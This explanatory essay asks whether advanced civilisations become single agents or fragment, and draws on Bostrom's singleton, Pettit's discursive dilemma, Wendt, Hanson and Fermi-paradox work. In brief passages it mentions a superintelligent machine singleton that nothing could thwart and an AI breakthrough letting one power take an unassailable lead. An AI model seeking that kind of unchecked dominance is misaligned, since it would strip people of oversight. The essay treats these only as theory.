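# Would Advanced Civilisations Be Unified, and What Can Human Behaviour Tell Us About the Values of Other Minds?

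## What it means for a civilisation to be one agent

An advanced civilisation is a society able to use energy and matter on the scale of its planetary system or beyond, whether its members are biological or artificial. Humans have not reached that scale, and astronomers have yet to find any concrete sign of life beyond Earth, let alone of technology, as Starr (2026) reported in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*. Beliefs about such societies therefore rest on theory and on extrapolation from a single species. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2026) avoids the word "civilisation" as anthropocentric and writes instead of "technologically capable entities", which need not be alive.

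Philosophers, political theorists, biologists and astronomers have asked whether a very powerful civilisation must come to act as a single agent, or would stay or become divided. They have also asked how much we can infer about the motives of non-human minds from human behaviour, including cruelty, kindness and indifference.

Whether a civilisation acts as one agent affects what its behaviour can tell us about its values. Suppose astronomers watched a distant society dismantle a planet that held life. The act would be evidence of what the society wants if the society acts as a unit. But if it consists of a thousand powers, none able to restrain the rest, the act is evidence about only one of them, possibly an unusual one. The human record presents the same difficulty. Humans have no joint will, so what "humanity" did to a forest or a conquered people is usually what some humans did while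 others objected or did not know. People also tend to answer both the question of unity and the question of values by extrapolating from human history, so a flaw in that method would undermine both answers.

### Command, shared values and enforced rules

A unified agent is a group whose actions fit one consistent set of goals. Writers often fail to distinguish three ways a group might become one. The first is command, where one authority decides and can make everyone else comply. The second is shared values, where nobody is in charge but all the actors want the same things. The third is enforced rules, where the actors want different things but follow a common code because they would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

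These arrangements break down for different reasons. Command ends when the authority falls or its orders stop arriving. Shared values can drift apart without anyone noticing, and a code stops working once cheating becomes hard to detect or punish. Showing that advanced societies will have strong governments therefore doesn't show that their members will agree about anything, and a society without a government might still be united.

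In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the ability to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart.

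Those examples all involve command, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require it. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together form an "agency" in a broad sense, and therefore a singleton. A moral code that spread until everyone followed it would also be a singleton. Bostrom suggests that such a code could spread by requiring its followers to favour one another. Once enough actors have joined and can monitor one another well enough, the holdouts find it in their own interest to join as well. To count as a singleton, the code has to prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society, so a bare agreement not to attack one another would presumably not be enough.

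Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It may contain an enormous variety of agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, hardly noticed by its inhabitants. All singletons, however, can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no participant can safely leave on its own. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, mainly because social units have long tended to grow larger and because some technologies may help a single power take and keep the lead.

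The definition is broad enough that someone can accept that advanced civilisations become singletons without accepting that they have rulers, a common culture, or anything resembling a mind. But the definition does exclude present-day humanity. Crawford takes up the astronomer Carl Sagan's question, "Who speaks for Earth?", and finds that nobody does. The International Academy of Astronautics has principles for handling an extraterrestrial signal, but they are voluntary and unenforceable. The discoverers should report to the Secretary-General of the United Nations, but in Crawford's view the UN has proved largely powerless in global crises because its members cannot agree.

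### When a group counts as an agent

Bostrom's "broad sense" of agency leaves open when a collection of individuals acts as one agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed a stricter account. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets out three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. These conditions don't require consciousness or a single body.

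List holds that firms, courts, churches and states can literally meet the conditions, and bases the argument on how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has that property, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields.

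This test excludes many groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Neither are workers on strike, or villagers who join forces to provide a public good. They act together, and may even share intentions, but each person still decides individually. A group can, however, be an agent despite deep internal disagreement. A state with bitter power struggles remains one as long as observers need to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

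A world state would easily meet this standard. A society under an enforced code would meet it if the code steered the society towards common ends as well as keeping the peace. A galaxy of like-minded cultures might not, since each culture might do just what it would have done alone, and treating the galaxy as an agent would then add nothing to the explanation. Bostrom would still count it as a singleton. Whether the galaxy is one agent hardly matters for predicting what its cultures will do, because their actions fit one set of goals either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who expects them to deliberate together or to answer for one another.

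Some philosophers reject the idea of group agents. They point out that members vote strategically, misreporting their opinions to steer the result, and that a group's "attitudes" can be understood only by looking at the individuals. This is a serious objection to List's claim that the group level is indispensable. But it doesn't strengthen the link between what a group does and what its members think, which is weak even when everybody votes honestly.

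### The discursive dilemma

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, starts from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in the working of courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, two things are true: the defendant's negligence caused the harm, and the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person. Each judge reasons without error, and they reach these opinions:

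| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court counts the votes in the last column, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts the votes on each premise and applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable, even though two of the three judges disagree, because a majority finds that the defendant caused the harm and a majority finds a duty of care. This happens when each premise has majority support but only a minority accepts both. Here only Judge C accepts both.

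Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that adopts the majority view on every question may end up with views that contradict one another, and keeping its views consistent may require it to adopt some that most members reject. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose tend to choose consistency, because they have to give reasons for what they do and act on them.

When three people vote on two premises, at least one of them must agree with the group's conclusion, because any two majorities share a member. With three premises, the group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these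 premises, so each would vote against the sacrifice. But every premise has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on each premise separately and accepts what follows, it will decide to give up the pay rise.

An outsider who saw only the outcome would conclude that these workers put safety ahead of pay, though none of them favoured the decision. Anyone who infers the values of a civilisation's members from its conduct could make the same mistake. Even a perfectly unified civilisation, with consistent goals and the power to pursue them, might do something that most or all of its members would have voted against. Its conduct would be good evidence about the group's goals but much weaker evidence about how kind or cruel its members are.

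It is unclear how often this would happen, since the examples are stylised and the two ways of counting agree when members' opinions line up neatly. But Pettit argues that the problem is hard to escape over time. A group that settles questions one by one will eventually face a question whose answer its earlier decisions imply but its present majority rejects. It must then either contradict itself or overrule that majority. A civilisation that honoured commitments thousands of years old would be especially exposed to this problem, because the members who made them would be long dead.

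### The Fermi question and light delay

Probably in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked three colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was, and they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones collected their recollections in *Where Is Everybody?*. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi estimating the chances of Earth-like planets, life and lasting technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. The Fermi question, why we see no one, is pressing because settlement could be quick by cosmic standards. Bostrom (2008) reckons in *Where Are They?* that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Astronomers have made more than 200 searches since 1960, mostly for radio signals. *Undetected past contacts with technological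 species* (2026) explains that the lack of detections limits how common detectable signals can be but leaves open whether the technologies exist. Several proposed answers to the Fermi question depend on unity, because they need everyone to behave alike, for instance by staying at home or hiding from us. But Bostrom notes that a single expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy, and Crawford sees no reason why many independent societies should all keep the same rules. Assuming that they would is called the monocultural fallacy, which means applying an explanation that could hold for one culture of one species to all cultures of all species at all times.

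Known physics allows no message to travel faster than light. The resulting light delay is a fraction of a second on Earth, but a little over four years between the Sun and the nearest other star, so a question and its answer would take more than eight. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so an exchange between opposite edges would take about 200,000 years. Such delays would strain any interstellar government. Distance also complicates the definition of a singleton. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of Earth would not count as one if independent space colonies lay within reach. Whether a civilisation is unified therefore depends partly on how far out one draws its border.

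### Stapledon's assumption

On 9 October 1948 the British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon lectured to the British Interplanetary Society in London at the invitation of Arthur C. Clarke (Centauri Dreams, *Star Maker the Philosophy of Olaf Stapledon*, 2011). In the published text, *Interplanetary Man?* (1948), Stapledon considers what would happen if humans found intelligent beings on other planets, and sees two possibilities, war and co-operation. He argues that a divided humanity would probably carry its "rival imperialisms" into space and destroy the native peoples, but that a united one might manage a "mutually profitable symbiosis" with them.

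Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, points out a gap in this reasoning. A united humanity could still arrive at a divided planet and have to deal with several alien powers at once, creating new chances for confusion and conflict. Stapledon never mentions this possibility. On Crawford's reading, he assumed that intelligent species would be politically united because he thought this was the only rational way for any species to run a planet.

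Stapledon had the beginnings of an argument. Earlier in the lecture he cites a suggestion by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that any species which gains atomic power before it unifies its world must destroy itself. If that were a law of nature, every species that had held such power for long would be united. But Stapledon applies the idea only to the human crisis of 1948, and he amends it to say that a species must discipline itself "to the true values" in time. The law also would not apply to species that had never had atomic power.

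He was just as confident about what those values were. He believed that any beings as developed as humans at their best would come to recognise the same ideal, a community of persons who respect and understand one another, and he called it "nonsense" to suppose they might permanently seek something quite different. Crawford finds this "little more than an assertion", and thinks it at least as likely that minds with separate origins would differ too much to deal with one another constructively.

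## The case that advanced societies become unified

Stapledon largely assumed that advanced species would be united. Later writers have argued for it, drawing on the history of states, on technology and on what people want from one another. Most of them have humanity in mind, so their reasoning applies to other civilisations only where the same causes would operate. Some of those causes look more universal than others. Any beings able to threaten one another could end up in an arms race, but a wish for equal standing might be limited to social animals like us.

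### From bands to states

Bostrom starts from a historical trend towards social organisation on larger scales. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since built multinational organisations, regional alliances and other forms of international governance. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the Earth had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. By 2003 it had fewer than 200. On average the number halved about every 260 years, and at that pace it would take roughly another 2,000 years to fall to one. But the decline has not been steady, and the number rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Wendt also concedes that it is difficult to count "states" three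 thousand years ago.

This kind of trend can also stall near its end. Polities have often grown by conquering their neighbours or by joining with them against a third party. A state that covered the whole planet would have no neighbours, so the last mergers would lack some of the competitive pressure that drove the earlier ones.

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) argues instead that city-states, taken together, have a much longer and stronger tradition than empires. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the present-day United States, against countless city-states in ancient Greece, Babylonia, medieval Italy, Mayan Mexico and elsewhere. Cities that joined larger unions, such as the Hanseatic League or the Swiss Confederation, often set limits to the union's growth in advance. Large states may seem normal only because we live at a time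 when they dominate. Ćirković ranks this among his weakest arguments, but considers the opposite reading of history equally weak. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, an earlier paper he wrote with Robert Bradbury, makes the same comparison but calls it doubtful that anything in human history resembles the usual path of an advanced civilisation.

Carneiro's figures and Ćirković's are compatible. Most of the polities that ever existed may have been small even though the number of independent ones has fallen greatly, and Bostrom's argument depends only on the fall. Moreover, Ćirković is mainly arguing against expansion. His "city-state" civilisation stays compact, lives mainly off its own planetary system and puts its effort into efficiency. Such a society could have a single government, and its short light delays would make governing easier. If he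 is right, the galaxy might contain many separate powers, each unified.

### Technology, crises and permanence

Besides citing the trend, Bostrom expects some future technologies to favour central control, including better surveillance (such as reliable lie detection), mind control, communications and AI. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, might also put one agency so far ahead that it could stop everyone else from catching up. A singleton could then form without general consent.

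A singleton could also form by consent. Besides arms races, independent powers may face other competition that pushes their societies in directions none of them wants. As such problems become more obvious, support for an authority that could solve them may grow, and a catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both grew out of world wars. But their member states kept their armies and their sovereignty, so both organisations fell far short of a singleton.

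Bostrom also names some developments that could work against unity. One is cryptography, which lets people communicate and do business in ways that no authority can monitor. As more of life moves online, this secrecy may make it harder to form a singleton that depends on strong central control. It might also weaken a singleton held together by an enforced code, though it would be less of a threat to one based on shared values.

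People may also decide that a singleton isn't worth the risk. At present a badly run state may lose its citizens to emigration, fall behind its rivals, suffer an invasion or learn from a better-run neighbour. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives, and the whole civilisation would suffer. Bostrom thinks that if the dangers outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely to form.

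The last step in his argument is that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might prevent every internal challenge and so last for ever. A simple model shows why permanence matters. Suppose a divided world has a probability *p* of uniting in any given century, and a united world has a probability *q* of breaking up. Over a very long time, the share of centuries spent united approaches *p*/(*p* + *q*). If both probabilities are 1 per cent, the world is united half the time. If *q* is zero, the share approaches 100 per cent however small *p* is, because the world has to unite only once.

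In the model, the chance of uniting stays the same over time. If it began at 1 per cent and halved every century, perhaps because settlers were scattering beyond any government's reach, the total chance of ever uniting would be only about 2 per cent. The civilisation might also die out before it united. So permanence makes unity the eventual outcome only if the civilisation survives and keeps having real opportunities to unite. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".

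### Wendt's inevitable world state

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, while Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable. Wendt tentatively guesses that it will emerge within 100 to 200 years, but says his argument doesn't depend on that figure. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or leader, and its members could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. He thinks the European Union is already not far from meeting the requirements on a regional scale.

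Wendt calls his argument teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end towards which it moves. A kitten, for example, doesn't try to become a cat, but it will become one unless disease or death prevents it. Wendt claims that a world state is the only stable arrangement, so the international system will keep changing until it becomes one. He denies that this means the future causes the present.

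Part of the pressure to unify comes from weapons. Wendt builds on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that the size a state needs to protect its people depends on how destructive weapons are. Gunpowder and artillery helped the monarchs of late medieval Europe defeat feudal lords and enlarge their territories. Missiles and nuclear weapons have since made even large states highly vulnerable. Deudney treats new weapons as coming from outside the system of states, and concludes only that integration is probable. Wendt adds that states that cannot trust one another always have a reason to invent deadlier weapons, so the system itself keeps increasing the pressure to unify.

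He doesn't think weapons alone would produce a world state. A government that expects nuclear retaliation is unlikely to attack, so nuclear powers may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. And even if everyone would be safer under a common power, they may not trust one another enough to create it.

Wendt finds the missing motive in what the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel called the struggle for recognition. To recognise people is to accept them as independent persons with rights under a shared law, whether or not one likes or admires them. Wendt argues that people want recognition about as much as physical safety, both for themselves and for their groups. The strong can force the weak to recognise them without recognising the weak in return. But Hegel thought a master gets little satisfaction from the recognition of a slave, whose opinion the master considers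 worthless, and those who lack recognition will fight for it when they can. Wendt concludes that only equal, mutual recognition is stable in the long run. Sovereign states cannot fully provide it, because each keeps the right to decide for itself whether to kill outsiders.

He describes five arrangements, each a response to the weaknesses of the one before:

| Arrangement | How states treat one another | Why it does not last |
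|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | As sovereign rivals that may fight limited wars | Wars grow costlier, and citizens see less reason to die in them |
| World society | As neighbours that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | As allies that defend one another | Any state can still leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition |
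| World state | As members under a common, enforceable law | Wendt expects it to last |

These are ideal types, and real history may slide back from one to another. To explain why peaceful neighbours would become allies, Wendt imagines three states. A and B have stopped fearing each other, and then C threatens to conquer B. A now has a reason to defend B, because if C succeeded, A would face a hostile power on a border it had considered safe.

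Wendt admits that the move from collective security to a world state is the most difficult step, because allies who reliably defend one another already seem to have what they need. He answers that recognition is secure only when it is an enforceable duty rather than a matter of goodwill. The great powers have the least to gain from accepting such a duty. Wendt expects them to accept it eventually, as small states and groups such as al-Qaeda acquire more destructive weapons and lesser powers combine into new rivals, until the great powers would lose more by staying out than by joining. But they could instead try to keep dangerous weapons out of other hands, or rely on deterrence, which Wendt has already accepted as a reason for nuclear states to stay separate.

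A world state might also break up again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts Immanuel Kant's fear that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, until "a soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy. If Kant was right, history could cycle indefinitely between world states and division. Wendt agrees that a despotic world state would be unstable, since it would deny its subjects recognition, but he concludes that the world state that lasts will treat its members as equals. He explains nationalism similarly, arguing that the colonies broke away from empires that didn't recognise them as equals, and that peoples who have won recognition can later join a larger union by consent.

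These replies make the theory hard to test. If mergers are progress towards a world state and break-ups prepare the way for one, almost any event fits. Wendt even argues that an Axis conquest of the world in the Second World War would only have delayed the outcome, because the conquered peoples would either have rebelled or gained recognition. He acknowledges that it is hard to know in advance where a process will end, and suggests three kinds of evidence: the long fall in the number of polities, the histories of existing states, and computer simulations. All three could support a tendency towards larger units, but it is much harder to see how they could show that the tendency must continue until only one unit is left.

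Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction. The objection is pointed because Wendt helped to found constructivism, the school of international relations known for his phrase "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon argues that Wendt neglects human agency while also relying on it, and that talk of inevitability distracts from the choices and conditions that could make a world state possible. Shannon does not attack teleology as such.

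Wendt's partial answer is that people can choose among many routes to a world state, can hurry or delay the process, and remain responsible for what they do along the way, but can't choose whether a world state eventually forms. Yet the process is complete only when the great powers give up their sovereignty, which is itself a choice. Wendt gives them reasons to do so, but good reasons don't guarantee that they will, even given a very long time.

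Even if the argument worked for humans, it would apply only to beings that want recognition. Wendt takes this desire from a philosophical account of the human self, and he mentions extraterrestrials only to set them aside. A species whose members didn't mind subordination might settle permanently into an unequal empire. Another might stay divided because its members didn't care what others thought of them.

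### Hanson's restrictive world government

Wendt would welcome a world state, but in *Our Likely Future Filter* the economist Robin Hanson expects one that he would consider a disaster. Hanson coined the term "great filter" for everything that stops dead matter from developing into a civilisation visible from far away. He suspects that a substantial part of this filter lies ahead of humanity, mainly in the form of a stable and restrictive world government.

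Hanson's forecast extends trends he sees today. Talk, travel and trade are merging the world's cultures into one that is increasingly prone to moral outrage, while states have become more capable, more centralised and broader in scope. If these trends continue, he expects a relatively "totalitarian" world government that intervenes in more areas of life on moral grounds and gets better at repressing the dissent that might end it. Our civilisation may fall before then, but he expects its successors to follow the same course, even if AI systems come to dominate society.

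Hanson considers four ways this might end. Free expeditions might settle other stars. Expeditions might leave but stay under Earth's permanent control, which he thinks would be extremely hard to achieve. A catastrophe might be so severe that no new civilisation arose in the half-billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. Or a world government might become entrenched and keep everyone at home, which he considers the greatest obstacle to settling the stars. Once there was nothing left to invent, such a government could do without flexibility or new ideas and would only have to maintain its capacities and its control.

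One reader commented that the long timescale counts against the forecast as well as for it. Hanson doubts that a catastrophe would be final, because life would have half a billion years to recover. But a world government would have to avoid collapse for just as long. Even if its chance of collapsing were only one in a million each year, it would probably collapse within the first million years. Another world government might replace it, as Hanson's trends suggest, but settlers could leave in between.

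In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson also writes that existing forms of government seem less competent and less accountable at larger scales, and that a world government of this kind probably wouldn't last long. He worries that better methods might change this. His example is futarchy, which he proposed, in which people would vote on goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to last as long as possible while keeping its residents content might be very good at preventing rivals. A lasting world government may therefore require better methods of governing, and the growth of states so far doesn't guarantee that anyone will develop them.

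### Dangerous technology and the need for restraint

Haldane's suggestion about atomic power and divided worlds is part of a broader argument. Technology gives a civilisation more and more ways to destroy itself, so the civilisations that last must be the ones that learned to cooperate. This selection effect could be very strong. A civilisation that runs a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself each century has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. We should therefore expect most very old civilisations to have reduced the risk to far below 1 per cent per century.

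But the selection is for low risk, which a civilisation might achieve in several ways. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that two equal rulers in a dispute need a judge with authority over both, so peace requires one supreme monarch. Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals could escape misery only by obeying a common power, but he did not believe that states needed one above them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because states protect their subjects' livelihoods, which makes a world of many states less miserable than a world of unprotected individuals. Hobbes thought that leagues between states could be useful "for the time they last". Kant proposed a voluntary federation whose members would keep their freedom.

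In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers a related danger, that competition will drive the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi identifies three conditions that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Only the first is a single authority, and if the defenders' advantage is large enough, rival powers might survive side by side without agreeing about anything.

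Defenders of a single authority can reasonably reply that leagues and deterrence have to work every time, and that over 100,000 years they probably won't. But a unified civilisation would face dangers of its own. As technology advances, people depend on an increasingly complex division of labour, and few city dwellers could now feed themselves without it. Competition might favour the most tightly integrated societies until a whole planet had merged into something like one organism, whose members could no more live alone than a liver cell can. Even reproduction might come under central control. Such a superorganism would in effect be a species with one member and one home, so a spreading defect, a bad bet on next year's harvest or a decision to end its own life could make it extinct.

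A well-coordinated planet could reduce these risks by storing food and preserving variety among its people and institutions. But animals have good instincts about danger because many animals with worse ones died. A planet with a single superorganism would have no such history, and it could not learn from a fatal mistake. If it were as likely to destroy itself as a divided civilisation, survival would not favour unity.

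Dependence also may not produce a single will. Countries that rely on one another for food and fuel can still have hostile governments, so dependence alone would not make them one agent by List's standard. The idea commits the monocultural fallacy if it is used to explain why we see no other civilisations. If 10,000 civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 99 per cent of them had merged and died in this way, 100 would still have escaped this fate, and any of them might have expanded.

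## The case that advanced societies fragment

The astrophysicist Michael Hart put this objection in its general form in 1975. He began with the observation that no intelligent extraterrestrials are on Earth now, and sorted the possible explanations into four classes. Interstellar travel might be infeasible. Extraterrestrials might lack the motivation or organisation to visit. They might not have had time to get here, or they might have come without our noticing. Hart rejected all four and concluded that the galaxy contains no other civilisations.

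Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, consider Hart's reply to what he called sociological explanations his most underappreciated argument. These explanations attribute the absence of alien visitors to their motives or social organisation. Hart imagined that the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega had chosen not to visit Earth in 600,000 BC. A thousand years later their culture might have become more interested in space travel, and a thousand years after that it might have changed again. Even if the Vegans never changed, their reluctance would not explain why nobody came from the planets of Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A sociological explanation works only if it holds for every species, whatever its biology or politics, at every stage of its history after it becomes capable of space travel.

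Explanations that fail this test commit the monocultural fallacy, a term that Wright and colleagues coined. Many popular answers to the Fermi question do so, including the ideas that civilisations ruin their climate, retreat into computer simulations or refuse to let immature species join an interstellar club. Each may be true of some civilisation. Wright and colleagues add that a species isn't a single culture either. Europeans in general had little or no interest in crossing the Atlantic before the fifteenth century, but small groups of them did it anyway.

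Hart's argument requires many cultures, but not divided species. It would work just as well for a galaxy of 1,000 united species that knew nothing of one another. His point about time applies even to a species with one government, unless that government can keep the same policy for ever, as Bostrom thinks a singleton might.

### How independent the cultures are

Suppose 1,000 cultures have been able to expand across the galaxy, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of choosing to. The chance that none of them expanded is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Near-universal reluctance to expand is therefore a poor explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations.

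The result depends heavily on the cultures choosing independently. If the 1,000 cultures belonged to ten blocs that each decided as one, there would be only ten independent choices, and the chance that nobody expanded would be about 90 per cent. A shared obstacle can have a similar effect. Suppose, for example, there is a 10 per cent chance that no culture can build a ship that survives the journey. The chance that nobody expands is then at least 10 per cent, however many cultures there are. That is more than 2,000 times the figure for 1,000 independent cultures.

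Cultures on different planets might also become alike because an older civilisation influenced the younger ones. This idea matters for the zoo hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations deliberately leave us alone and so needs all of them to cooperate. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) contains a test of whether such influence is possible between one civilisation and the next to arise:

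*H* = *c*²*t*² − *d*²

Here *t* is the time between the appearance of the two civilisations, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, the older civilisation can get a signal to the younger one before the younger one becomes intelligent. If two civilisations are 30,000 light years apart and the second arises a million years after the first, a message can be waiting for it. If it arises only 10,000 years after the first, it will be on its own for 20,000 years before any message arrives.

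Long gaps between civilisations may be normal. If 1,000 civilisations arose at random times over five billion years, the average gap would be five million years, and only about 2 per cent of the gaps would be shorter than the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the galaxy. An early civilisation could therefore reach most of its successors in time if it lasted and kept transmitting. But a positive *H* means only that a message could arrive, and the younger civilisation might ignore it.

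### How distance divides a species

Wright and colleagues give a reason to expect cultures that descend from one species to divide. They regard culture as a product of coordination and collective action. Coordinating is harder when messages are slow, and rulers find it harder to coerce people who are far away. The colonies of the European powers developed distinct cultures for these reasons, and some home countries kept control only by paying to send soldiers across an ocean. Radio can make a planet more uniform, but it is far too slow to do the same between stars.

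Wright and colleagues conclude that coordination fails once the delay between colonies is a substantial fraction of a lifetime, or much longer than cultures take to change. They write that "an interstellar Napoleon" could not hope to control colonies more than one "light-lifetime" away. A species that settled many planetary systems would become what they call a supercivilisation, a large set of widely separated civilisations with distinct cultures. Any features these civilisations shared would come from their common origin. Wright and colleagues see a precedent in the first hominids to leave Africa, whose tribes spread on foot and could pass news only by word of mouth, so no common culture could unite them.

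Human empires give a rough idea of how much delay a government can tolerate. According to *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires*, an essay on science fiction, none ever extended more than about 110 days' journey from its capital. The essay gives no source for this figure, and it is probably too low. Spain held the Philippines for more than three centuries, although a letter from Manila could take a year or more to reach Madrid. The figure is still useful as a yardstick:

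| Distance | Delay for a one-way message | Compared with 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| Across the orbit of Neptune | About 8 hours | 0.3 per cent |
| From the Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 14 times as long |
| Across the galaxy | About 100,000 years | About 330,000 times as long |

Signals take hours to cross a planetary system but years to reach another star, so the exact delay a government can tolerate hardly matters. A government with a limit of either one day or two years can manage its whole planetary system but no other star.

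Empires with slow communications had to leave many decisions to people locally. According to an essay in The Space Review, a command could arrive after the facts had changed, and distant communities learned to live with the uncertainty. Some requirements of current space law would be hard to meet across interstellar distances. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must provide "continuing supervision" of the private missions they authorise, and they keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they launch. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, doubts that governments could continuously monitor even a settlement on Mars. States might therefore keep legal authority over settlements around other stars long after losing practical control of them.

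Settlers might not even occupy a compact territory. Wright and colleagues consider ships that travel at only a ten-thousandth of the speed of light and take on the order of 100,000 years to reach a nearby star. During that time the stars move and mix, carrying their colonies with them, so Wright and colleagues compare the civilisation's spread to the mixing of a gas. They calculate that it would fill the galaxy in at most a billion years, even if each colony launched a ship only once every 10,000 years. By then, a colony might have neighbours with which it had had no contact since their founders left home.

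At still greater distances, communication becomes impossible because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond a horizon from which no signal can return. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilisation spread between galaxies at more than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupied could never reach its home galaxy.

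None of these limits would apply if messages could travel faster than light. Wright and colleagues suggest that a single government could then rule the galaxy. The limits on coordination would also be weaker for beings that lived much longer than humans, or whose cultures changed much more slowly. If individuals lived for a million years, light could travel ten times the width of the galaxy in one lifetime.

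Distance also affects coordination more directly than it affects agreement. Colonies that can't take orders from a common ruler may keep wanting the same things for a long time because they started out alike. Wright and colleagues allow for shared features, but such features make the colonies less independent than the 1,000 cultures in the example. A reluctance to visit inhabited planets, for instance, might pass from the founders to most of their descendants.

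### Colonies that lose interest

Cultural change can also limit expansion. Hart's conclusion holds only if a species that starts to settle the galaxy keeps going. Gros questions this in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, because human societies have often changed their character within a few thousand years. Gros divides civilisations into expanding and stagnant ones, counts each colony as a separate civilisation, and allows any of them to switch between the two states or die out. If civilisations stop expanding often enough, their total number levels off instead of growing exponentially. The galaxy could then contain many civilisations that have never reached us.

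According to the equations, the total stays bounded only if *g* is smaller than *s* × *d*. Here *g* is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds colonies, minus the rate at which expanding civilisations die out; *s* is the rate at which expanding civilisations become stagnant; and *d* is the probability that a stagnant civilisation dies out before expanding again.

Suppose that civilisations add, on average, one colony for every ten periods of expansion. Their total number will then grow without limit unless more than one in ten stagnant civilisations die out before they revive. If none died out, they would all eventually revive, and the total would keep growing however often civilisations lost interest in expanding. Gros's answer to Hart therefore depends on extinction as well as loss of interest.

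It also depends on colonies not reliably inheriting their founders' commitment to expansion. If some lineages did inherit it, they would send out more colonies than the rest and become more common.

### Selection at the frontier

Hanson (1998) builds a mathematical model of this kind of selection in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that nothing can outrun light, that technology has stopped improving and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets to keep it. The colonists must also differ enough in their values, or change enough over time, and be free to act on those values. The race must last long enough for selection to take effect.

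Suppose each colony launches *N* seeds, and on average one in every *A* survives the journey. Each colony will then found *N*/*A* new ones, as long as empty oases are plentiful. If each generation moves forward a distance *x* in time *T*, which includes the time spent growing before launch, the frontier advances at speed *x*/*T*. Hanson shows that the colonists at the leading edge will be those who maximise *x*/*T* while keeping *N*/*A* at 1 or more.

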